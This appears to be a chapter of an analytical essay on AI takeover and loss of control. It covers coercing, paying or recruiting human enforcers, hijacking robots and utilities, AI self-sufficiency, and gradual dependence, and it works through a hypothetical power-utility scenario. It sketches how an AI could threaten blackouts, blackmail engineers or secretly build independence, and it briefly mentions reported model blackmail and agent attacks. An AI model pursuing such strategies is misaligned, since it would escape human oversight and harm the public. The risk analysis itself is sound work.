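The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on threats to human survival, replied to the RAND study a month later. It mainly objected that those who seize power seldom kill all their subjects and instead show enough strength to make resistance look pointless. It argued that an AI that gained control this way could take as long as it liked to do anything else, including causing human extinction, so control is the first thing to worry about. It also objected that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods.

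Vermeer's team deliberately asked only about extinction, so most of this doesn't refute its answer. But it does mean the answer gives little reassurance about a takeover.

The organisation's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed 1,150 people. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, then surrendered. Those deaths were about 0.013% of the population, or one person in 7,800. The arithmetic is right, but it covers only the bombing. The two countries had already been fighting for four days, and some 2,300 Dutch soldiers died in the campaign. Counting each person once, the total is about 3,300 deaths, or 0.036% of the population, which is almost three times as many but still a tiny share.

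A bigger problem is that the percentage leaves out the German army. Germany attacked with about 750,000 men and 759 tanks, while the Dutch had 280,000 men and one tank. By the time the Germans threatened to bomb Utrecht next, the Dutch air force had almost nothing left. The Dutch command surrendered because it couldn't stop the bombers and expected them to return.

An AI without soldiers could copy part of this. The agent at the captured utility can cut off one district's electricity and threaten the next. Unlike the German occupiers, it can't arrest an engineer who is about to cut its cables, or take over the engineer's job. When Dutch railway workers went on strike in September 1944, the Germans brought in their own staff to keep military trains running. The agent would have to punish strikers from a distance, perhaps by blacking out a whole district, which would also hurt the people there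 who still worked for it.

A threat also works only against people who can't get rid of whoever is making it. If the government can still switch off the agent's servers, a threat to the next district gives the government a reason to do so sooner.

So the example supports the claim that rulers can gain control while killing very few people, but not that they can do so without enforcers. The people also got their country back after five years, when Allied armies defeated Germany. If an AI ruled the whole world, there would be no outside army to defeat it.

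### Hired, persuaded and coerced people

An AI could look for people to act as its enforcers, as human rulers do. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, imagines a data centre full of AI systems more capable than Nobel Prize winners and asks whether they could take over the world. He calls their lack of bodies the best counterargument, but doubts that effective control requires a physical presence. People already do many things for someone they have never met. In a footnote, he adds that AI systems could manipulate large numbers of people or "simply pay" them.

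Paying people is the easiest method while nobody suspects anything. The agent at the utility could send a locksmith an ordinary work order to change the locks at the control centre. The locksmith would do the job, receive the usual fee and never learn who had ordered it. Once the conflict was in the open, the bank could freeze the company's account, and a locksmith who had read the news might refuse the job. Hired people who don't know whom they are working for can help an AI prepare to seize power, but are much less useful for keeping it.

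People who knowingly side with the AI are more dependable. In the scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures*, two AI systems announce that they are the new government. More than a few per cent of humanity, but less than half, accept them, mostly because they would rather join a rising power than fight it. Their supporters include the employees of a company that made entertainment robots, who know what the technology can do. A world war follows between the supporters and the people who reject the AI government. The AI systems don't need to build an army, because their supporters fight for them.

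That story is fiction, and nobody knows how many people would join. But an AI wouldn't need a majority. Even 1% of humanity is about 80 million people, though it would matter a great deal whether they included soldiers, police officers and power engineers.

Coerced people are even less reliable. The models that threatened to reveal a supervisor's affair needed only an email account, so an AI may not need any physical capability to start coercing someone. Continuing is harder, because a blackmailed engineer knows that something is wrong and may work slowly, make deliberate mistakes or tell a colleague. The AI would have to watch the engineer closely and have some way to carry out its threats. Human tyrants often solve this problem by making people inform on each other, and an AI could try the same.

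All three methods also fail if people learn in time how to remove the AI. People who obey because resistance looks hopeless may stop obeying once resistance looks feasible.

### Existing machines

An AI could also use machines that people have already built. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots, including driverless cars, drones, and household and business robots, may be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. An attacker who found a flaw common to many of these machines could command them all at once.

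They worry most about advanced AI in a robot that can move freely, handle objects skilfully and do its own computing on board. Most of today's machines have only some of these abilities. A driverless car can go almost anywhere in a city but can't pick up objects, and a factory arm can fit a part to within a fraction of a millimetre but is bolted to the floor.

Such machines are therefore much better at doing harm than at repairing things. Waymo's stalled cars held up an ambulance and a fire crew without anyone intending it. An AI that controlled the cars could block the road to a data centre on purpose, which might help it stay in power for a few hours. But the cars would run out of charge, and they couldn't refuel the data centre's generators or replace a failed transformer.

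In RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise, the AI controlled water and electricity systems as well as robots. Those systems are more useful than robots to a would-be ruler because half a million people may obey orders to keep their water on, even though a pump controller can't physically pursue anyone.

Vermeer and colleagues point out that a society that uses robots for much of its repair work may have too few trained people left to fix things after an attack. They recommend that manufacturers build in security from the start and favour specialised robots over general ones. They concede that most, if not all, restrictions on what robots can do would have an economic cost.

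The United States imposed one such restriction in late July 2026, when it banned imports of some Chinese humanoid and four-legged robots, citing national security and cybersecurity, according to *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. The market is concentrated enough for a single bad update to matter. Two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, shipped about three quarters of the roughly 19,100 humanoid robots that the research firm Smart Analytics Global counted in the first half of 2026.

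### Self-sufficient AI

A ruler that relies on workers can lose power when they stop working. To avoid that weakness, an AI would have to be able to do without people altogether. In January 2026 Cotra, who later helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, proposed the term "self-sufficient AI population" for AI systems that can do this, along with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that sustain them. If every human suddenly died, the AI systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely.

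This standard is very demanding, because just to stay switched on, the AI systems would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace everything they run on. For a while they could add copies by making their software more efficient. After that, robots would have to make more hardware by mining high-purity quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips, and building the data centres and power stations to run them. As materials ran short, the AI systems would have to invent substitutes. Byrnes's AI, which scavenges chips and solar panels from its neighbours, would meet the standard only if it eventually learned to make its own.

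An AI's self-sufficiency depends on what people have built as well as on its own capability. An AI might be able to run power stations through robots, but if people still did that work when they all died, it might not have enough robots to keep the grid going. Cotra expects companies to automate such work quickly once they can.

The idea is most relevant to extinction. AI systems that killed everyone before they could look after themselves would, in Cotra's words, "be taking themselves down with us". An AI that wants to survive therefore has a good reason to wait, but that doesn't protect us from one that wrongly thinks it is ready. Vermeer justifies the fourth requirement differently, arguing that an AI that stopped working halfway couldn't finish killing the survivors.

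Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control before they were self-sufficient, while people still did key physical jobs for them. They might also become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they needed, perhaps in secret. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures*, the AI systems also rule first, with human help, and privately build their robot economy afterwards, when people no longer have the power to investigate.

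### How soon AI could do without people

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about when a self-sufficient AI population will exist. Cotra thinks one might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, gives 50 years as his median, and thinks there is a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

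Lee's pessimism comes partly from watching robots that worked well spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he reported on Starship's wheeled food-delivery robots, which seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and Lee suspects that repairs and thin profits held them back. Waymo's cars can now drive themselves, but building enough of them to replace most taxis will still take years.

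Much of the argument is about whether robots are limited more by their bodies or their brains. Lee stresses the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Cotra suspects that the brains are the bigger problem, as she thinks they were for driverless cars. If she is right, the robots that factories already produce could become useful fairly suddenly with better AI.

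*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) offers some support for Cotra. It names control and cost as the main barriers to skilful robots, and notes that a surgical robot operated by a person can peel a quail egg without damaging the membrane inside. So machines delicate enough for skilled work do exist. But a surgical robot stays in one room and has technicians to look after it, so the example doesn't address Lee's worries about cost and durability.

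Cotra asked whether Lee would accept extrapolating to the number of robots that AI systems would need, if robot bodies were good enough and production doubled every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing tends to follow a predictable curve once it gets going, but said that repairs don't, and that making more robots doesn't help if their elbow motors wear out after a week.

Rough arithmetic supports both of them. Bank of America's researchers expect manufacturers to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, nearly doubling shipments each year. If the doubling continued, manufacturers would have built 100 million by early 2036, about when Cotra's ten years end. Lee mentions 100 million as the low end of what replacing people might take. But if each robot lasted only a week, keeping 100 million at work would require 5.2 billion new ones a year. Robots that lasted ten times as long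 would need a tenth as many replacements, which would help as much as more than three years of doubling production.

They also disagree about tacit knowledge, which is skill that people have but haven't written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears and leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things such as which settings keep a particular machine from malfunctioning.

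Cotra answers that chip factories are a bottleneck for the whole AI industry, so companies have a strong incentive to train AI systems to do those jobs before anyone disappears. Cotra adds that future systems may learn fast enough to start from the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee wonders how profitable the automation would be, since most routine work in these factories is probably automated already, and the remaining workers are there for when something breaks.

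The same difficulty recurs throughout supply chains. A chip factory depends on mines, chemicals, transport and spare parts, and few companies have much reason to automate every supplier. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill these gaps, much as language models learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time. Lee expects companies to buy cheap specialised machines that do 95% to 99% of a job and to hire a person for the rest, such as climbing a telephone pole.

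Lee's account of how businesses behave seems persuasive for the next several years, because a company can make a good profit from 99% automation and has little reason to pay for the last 1%. An AI that wanted to get rid of people would have a reason to automate the last 1% that companies don't have, and it might know a cheaper way to do it. Cotra thinks that highly intelligent systems could skip conventional robots and develop tiny self-copying machines based on biology, and she is reluctant to give this a very low probability. Lee thinks such a technology could take decades to develop.

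### How many robots there are

Factories around the world had 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed more than 600,000 that year, and the federation expects them to install 806,000 in 2029, so the number of robots is growing steadily, not doubling every year. Nearly all of this growth could happen without making AI any more self-sufficient, because these robots usually do one job in one place.

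Humanoid robots are far fewer, and estimates of their number differ. The federation put 2025 sales at 7,000 worldwide, excluding consumer and military robots, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Counterpoint Research counted 16,000 installations that year, according to Bug's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica*.

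The counts for the first half of 2026 are higher but no closer together. Smart Analytics Global's figure of 19,100 is almost four times its figure for a year earlier. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives a slightly higher number. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) quotes the head of a Chinese industry body as saying that China alone had shipped more than 40,000, or 97% of the world total. An industry body has some reason to give a high count, but all the figures point to rapid growth from a very small base.

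Shipments are also a poor guide to what the robots can do. Many of the humanoids the federation counted in 2025 went to research institutions or to companies that wanted AI training data, and weren't doing productive work. Even carmakers, among the keenest early customers, were trying out at most a few dozen in each plant. An ninh Thủ đô reports that by mid-2026 industry and commerce were taking more than 70% of shipments, up from about 50% a year earlier, but that relatively few robots were doing economically valuable work yet.

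The robots also lack a mature supply chain. Elon Musk has said that nearly all the parts in Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, are new and that no supply chain for them exists yet. A robot workforce that had to repair itself would need factories to make all those parts and robots to run the factories.

Cotra and Lee mostly agree on what to watch. Cotra wants graphs of how good robot hands are and how many humanoids factories are making. Lee would look above all at how much the robots cost and how easy they are to repair. Cheap, reliable robots would change his mind even if their hands were clumsy, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs.

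### How many people an AI would need

AI systems may be able to manage with far fewer people long before they can do without them entirely. Cotra suggests tracking how many human workers an AI population still needs and how skilled they have to be. She guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and Lee seems to agree. She would like someone to map the whole supply chain from mines to data centres and find out how many of those people could die without affecting the AI.

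An AI may stop needing skilled human workers before it stops needing large numbers of them. Cotra describes unskilled workers wearing head cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do next. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts something similar at the start of a robot boom, with AI systems designing the robots and managing the human workers who build them. Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could replace everyone, if people were willing to go along with it, though he hopes they wouldn't be.

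Cotra and Lee differ on how small the human workforce could get. Cotra thinks a few thousand people might be enough if millions of robots did nearly everything else. Lee expects the number to be much larger because the remaining jobs are spread all over the world. If an essential material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there when a machine jams.

The number of human workers an AI still needs matters more for a takeover than the date it becomes fully self-sufficient. An AI ruler that needed 10 million workers in thousands of places would depend on only one person in 800, but they would have to be the right people. Workers at any of a few hundred crucial sites could bring it down by walking out, so it would have to watch them all. If it needed only a thousand people, it could house them in one guarded compound. Cotra points out that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds,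 a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine how much this dependence protects people. In the model, AI systems compete to multiply, and those that share the same technology can all fail together. People can then restore the ones that have treated them well. If AI can't restore itself, it becomes more exposed to failures as the human population shrinks, and as AI dwindles, it does people less harm. Under the model's assumptions, this keeps AI from driving the number of humans to zero.

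The protection people get from AI systems needing their help weakens as those systems learn to repair themselves. It also requires people to tell helpful systems from harmful ones. Checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit, so people are tempted to leave it to others. And as AI systems multiply, the limited help people can give is spread over more of them, so each has less to gain from treating people well.

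The AI systems in the model don't plan ahead, whereas a real one might work towards independence while it still needed help. The result also concerns only whether people survive. An AI that needed human mechanics would have a reason to keep some of them alive and healthy, but it could still tell them what to do through an earpiece. Lo and Zhao recommend setting up reliable ways to evaluate AI systems, and to reward the ones that benefit people, while those systems still depend on human help.

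## How an accident could lead to lasting loss of control

People also depend on AI systems, and this may be how an accident turns into something worse. By definition, people can recover from an accident but not from a takeover, so no event can be both at once. But an accident could become a takeover if the accident, or the way people respond to it, took away the means of recovery, much as a treatable infection can become untreatable when a patient goes without treatment.

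### Ten years at the repaired utility

The repaired utility had its power and water back by the afternoon after its accident. Suppose it has 60 substations, and each crew can check and restart four a day by hand. With 15 crews, it could restart the whole network in a day without any AI. The region's hospitals and waterworks have enough stored fuel and water for three days.

An inquiry finds that the engineers took eleven minutes to isolate the fault, and that a newer AI system would have taken two seconds. The board therefore sensibly puts the newer system in charge of emergency operation. When a storm hits the following winter, the system reroutes power so quickly that staff at the dialysis clinic notice nothing.

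From then on, the crews have less and less to do. The AI system beats them in three annual exercises in a row, so the company cancels the exercise. It stops taking apprentices and doesn't replace people who retire. After five years it has five crews left, and after ten it has one. The time needed to restart the network by hand is

days = 60 / (4 × number of crews)

so it has risen from one day to three, and then to 15.

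Once the fifth crew breaks up, recovery is no longer routine. With four crews, a restart takes almost four days, and the hospitals have only three days of fuel. A failure of the AI system that would earlier have meant a few miserable days would now probably kill people, even if everyone responded well. The crew can break up just because someone retires, without anything going wrong at the utility that day.

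The utility can still go back to 15 crews, but if a crew takes two years to train, they won't be ready until two years after it decides to do so. It won't have that much warning before a fault.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* proposes judging a recovery both by its speed and by whether it leaves people able to change course later. Gruetzemacher has far larger disasters in mind, but by the second standard the utility recovered badly from its first accident. It restored power within a day, but then gradually gave up its only alternative to AI.

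### A malfunction in a vital service

In the tenth year, a faulty update makes the AI system disconnect substations more or less at random. The system has no hidden aims and doesn't resist, so the engineers switch it off at once. The previous version doesn't work with the substations' new equipment, and the one remaining crew needs 15 days. On the third day, with the hospitals' fuel nearly gone, the engineers switch the faulty system back on, because a network that works two thirds of the time is better than none. They now have to keep running a system they can't correct until they have trained new crews or the supplier has found the fault.

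In the years before the update, the utility was in what Stix and colleagues call a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get for itself, enough capability and access to cause loss of control as soon as something sets it off. They compare it to sitting on a powder keg. People could bring it about by misjudging a system, accepting a risk because the system is useful, or trying to keep up with competitors. An AI system could also bring it about by gaining access that nobody meant it to have, as the agent at the captured utility did.

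The trigger could be misalignment or a pure malfunction, and Stix and colleagues argue that pure malfunctions would remain even if researchers solved misalignment. A system with exactly the right aims would still have to run without a serious fault for as long as it was in service. Nobody could prove in advance that it would, since people often discover a type of fault only when it happens. Every change to the system, its permissions or its surroundings also brings a new chance of failure. After several years without a serious fault, people may not know whether their safeguards are working or the fault just hasn't occurred yet. Stix and colleagues conclude that once society is in this state, most paths eventually lead to loss of control.

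Part of this conclusion follows from the definition. If a state of vulnerability is one in which a malfunction is enough to cause loss of control, then a malfunction in that state will of course cause it. The rest depends on how often such malfunctions happen, which Stix and colleagues don't estimate. Let p be the chance of one in any given year. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^30

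which is 26% if p is 1%, but only 0.3% if p is 0.01%. "Eventually" could therefore mean long after the utility has replaced the system.

The argument is stronger for society as a whole. If a thousand utilities each run such a system, and faults are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one system malfunctions this way within 30 years, even if p is only 0.01%. But the malfunction would probably affect only one region, and the other 999 utilities could send repair crews if they still employed any.

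Stix and colleagues would prefer society to stay out of the state of vulnerability, but they think economic and strategic pressures make this implausible. As a fallback, they propose keeping any trigger from causing loss of control for as long as possible, through testing, monitoring, limits on what a system can affect, and emergency plans that are easy to carry out. For the utility, the most useful plan would be to keep at least five crews, because they could restart a substation whatever fault had shut it down.

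### When nobody is willing to switch it off

An AI system can become too disruptive to switch off even if it never malfunctions. Suppose the update goes well. On very cold evenings there isn't enough power for everyone. The company has told the system to protect the company's income, so it cuts off homes before data centres, which pay more. Residents complain, but the company doesn't want to lose its best customers. The city council could order the company to switch the system off, but that would mean 15 days without power, so the council backs down. Some years later the company's managers want to change the rule too, but by then they can only find out what a change would do to the network by asking the AI system.

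Gruetzemacher uses the term "slow capture" for a process in which critical sectors come to depend on AI, people lose their skills, and oversight weakens, until institutions no longer have meaningful control. He classes it as accidental.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that something similar could happen to whole societies. It starts from the idea that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. People vote and choose what to buy, but they also do the work, pay taxes and staff the police and the army. A government that treats them badly enough risks losing their cooperation. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour. If AI systems did most of the work, companies and governments could prosper without most people. The paper compares such governments to those that live on oil revenue, which have less reason to listen to their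 citizens.

Competition tends to weaken human control, since a company that supervises its AI systems closely may lose business to one that doesn't. People also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which leaves them more dependent on AI when it does. The utility's missing apprentices are an example. For a while people might be richer than ever, which would make them less likely to notice they were losing influence. In the worst case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs.

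Kulveit and colleagues think that using a healthy institution to rescue a failing one can backfire. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government supports everyone by taxing AI profits. People then depend on a government that no longer depends on them. In the same way, voters near the utility could elect a council that promised to stand up to the company, but the council might not keep its promise if most of its taxes came from the data centres.

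In this account, no AI system has to seek power, and each can do exactly what its owner asked. Stix and colleagues, by contrast, consider loss of control implausible without a malfunction. The difference matters for prevention, because testing the system that cuts off homes first would reveal no fault. Someone would have to check who could still change its instructions.

But people can depend on something without losing control of it. Most regions couldn't get through two weeks without electricity, yet people can change who supplies it, and on what terms, without interrupting the supply. The utility might likewise replace its AI system with another supplier's without going back to manual operation. Chin and colleagues go further and suggest that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems.

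Losing the crews leads to a lasting loss of control only if people have no other way to replace the system, for instance because all the suppliers build on the same AI model and set the same priorities. That would amount to a takeover, even though no AI had planned one.

### Damage that adds up

An accident can also leave people less able to cope with the next one. Suppose an AI error causes a two-day outage at the utility three winters in a row. Each time, the engineers repair everything, so each outage is an ordinary accident. But the company pays compensation out of its maintenance budget, two experienced engineers leave, and residents stop believing official announcements. If the company needs 18 months to rebuild its reserves, it starts each winter weaker than the last. In the fourth winter, the network collapses in an ordinary storm that it would once have survived. Residents had ignored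 an appeal to save power that might have prevented the collapse.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, develops this idea on the scale of civilisation. She contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, in which an extremely capable AI suddenly overwhelms humanity, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions wear down society's ability to recover until a triggering event causes a permanent collapse.

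Her main scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have destroyed trust in public information, and surveillance has weakened democracy. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. An accident could have the same effect as the attack, because the earlier damage is the main reason the blackout is so hard to recover from.

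One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast trouble can spread, but economies recovered from it, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent. She leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and how anyone would recognise them in time.

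Fixing one AI system would do little to prevent such a collapse. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), no single AI system or defining event causes this kind of loss of control. Preventing it therefore depends in large part on managing how AI enters society and making sure people can still meet their needs. Such a collapse would not be a takeover, because it might leave nobody in charge.

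Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. consider only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies also notice what is happening to them, argue about it and fight back. After the second winter outage, for example, the engineers' union might strike for more crews, or a politician might win an election by promising to bring back the manual exercises.

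The criticism is somewhat unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues discuss attempts to resist and explain why they might fail, and Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries along the way. But neither paper shows that resistance would usually come too late. Jedlička doesn't assume that resistance would make things safe either, since fear of advanced AI could provoke serious social conflict before the technology arrives.

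### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more systematic reason to expect that failures will stay correctable. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and that people can stay in control without drastic measures. They present this as the most likely outcome, not a certainty.

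Much of their case rests on how slowly organisations adopt new technology when mistakes are dangerous. They looked at about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting what they will do or what will happen to them, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old, partly because complex models can fail in ways that tests don't reveal. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The developer had trained it partly on whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which often meant that the doctor had already spotted the problem.

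On this view, an AI system would have to prove itself for years on less important work before being put in charge of the utility's emergencies, and a single inquiry would not be enough. If the system took its instructions too literally, people would find out during that earlier work, where it could do little harm.

Once AI reached vital services, engineers would have many ways to control it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the value of having a person approve every action, because the person tends to start approving without checking. They prefer methods from ordinary safety engineering, such as spare components, circuit breakers, equipment that falls back to a safe state, and actions that people can undo. They also expect more and more human jobs to consist of supervising AI. That would preserve some of the expertise that people lose in slow capture, although supervising a system is a different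 skill from restarting a substation.

Companies also have commercial reasons to be careful. Among self-driving car firms, Waymo had the best safety results and outcompeted the others, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Regulators can punish carelessness where the market doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor share some of Kasirzadeh's concern about slow, systemic harm, which they consider more important than sudden catastrophe if AI is a normal technology. But they think such harm is unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

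They also acknowledge that they might be wrong, because competition could push companies into reckless deployment, or a company could become so large that its failure would cause many others. People might also adopt AI faster than regulators could respond. They concede that regulators were slow to deal with social media, partly because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm, whereas anyone can see a car crash. Slow capture seems more like social media, because nothing visibly goes wrong when a crew retires.

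Slow adoption of AI protects better against a sudden malfunction than against dependence. Factories took decades to get much benefit from electricity, yet modern societies now depend on it. Years of good work by an AI on small tasks are the kind of evidence that would persuade a utility it no longer needed its human crews.

Spare components also help less if they share a weakness. If the utility runs two AI systems that each fail on one day in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both will fail on about one day in a million. But if a tenth of each system's failures come from a shared fault, both will fail on about one day in 10,000, a hundred times as often. This problem is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor want competition between many AI models.

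The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group that forecasts AI progress, disputes two more basic parts of the argument, that advanced AI will spread slowly and that controlling AI systems is enough even if nobody has aligned their aims. If AI spreads faster, the utility might go from 15 crews to one in much less than ten years, and if control isn't enough, its fallback equipment might fail.

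### What accidents have changed so far

The incidents of 2025 and 2026 give Narayanan and Kapoor some support. People regained control in the publicly known cases, and Railway, Amazon and others then tightened permissions or added safeguards. Similarly, the earlier Flash Crash led to new circuit breakers.

But tighter permissions haven't led to less use. Waymo's cars were back on the road a day after they blocked streets in San Francisco. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor saw no rapid adoption of AI in tasks where errors have serious consequences, and they called the speed of adoption a key figure to watch. CISA's May 2026 warning about agents in critical systems suggests that it is no longer safe to assume adoption will be slow, though it doesn't show how fast adoption is. Tighter permissions may even encourage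 wider use, because a company that has just made its agents safer can more easily justify using them for something else.

The economy as a whole shows little sign of gradual disempowerment so far. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that US growth has been average and unemployment is below 5%. Employment is rising even in some jobs that looked easy to automate. This is evidence against rapid displacement, but national statistics would barely change if a utility lost its last few crews.

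In the same essay, Kapoor and Narayanan warn that hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended against AI-assisted cyberattacks, and they find the US government's efforts to make society more resilient underwhelming. Their optimism depends on people doing this ordinary safety work, so it is weakest for the services where a lasting failure would do the most harm.

The most direct evidence about human backup comes from San Francisco, where Waymo had enough staff to help its cars on an ordinary day but not during the power cut. A backup that copes with every routine failure can therefore still be too small for a major one. In the same way, the utility's five crews would be too few for a major failure if two were on holiday.

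Most of the changes companies have announced since these accidents limit or monitor what an AI system does. Few help people stay able to do its work themselves. Grigorev's is an exception, because running destructive commands himself keeps him in practice. A hospital or utility could measure how much it depends on its AI system by switching the system off on a quiet day, ready to restart, and timing how long staff take to restore normal service without it.
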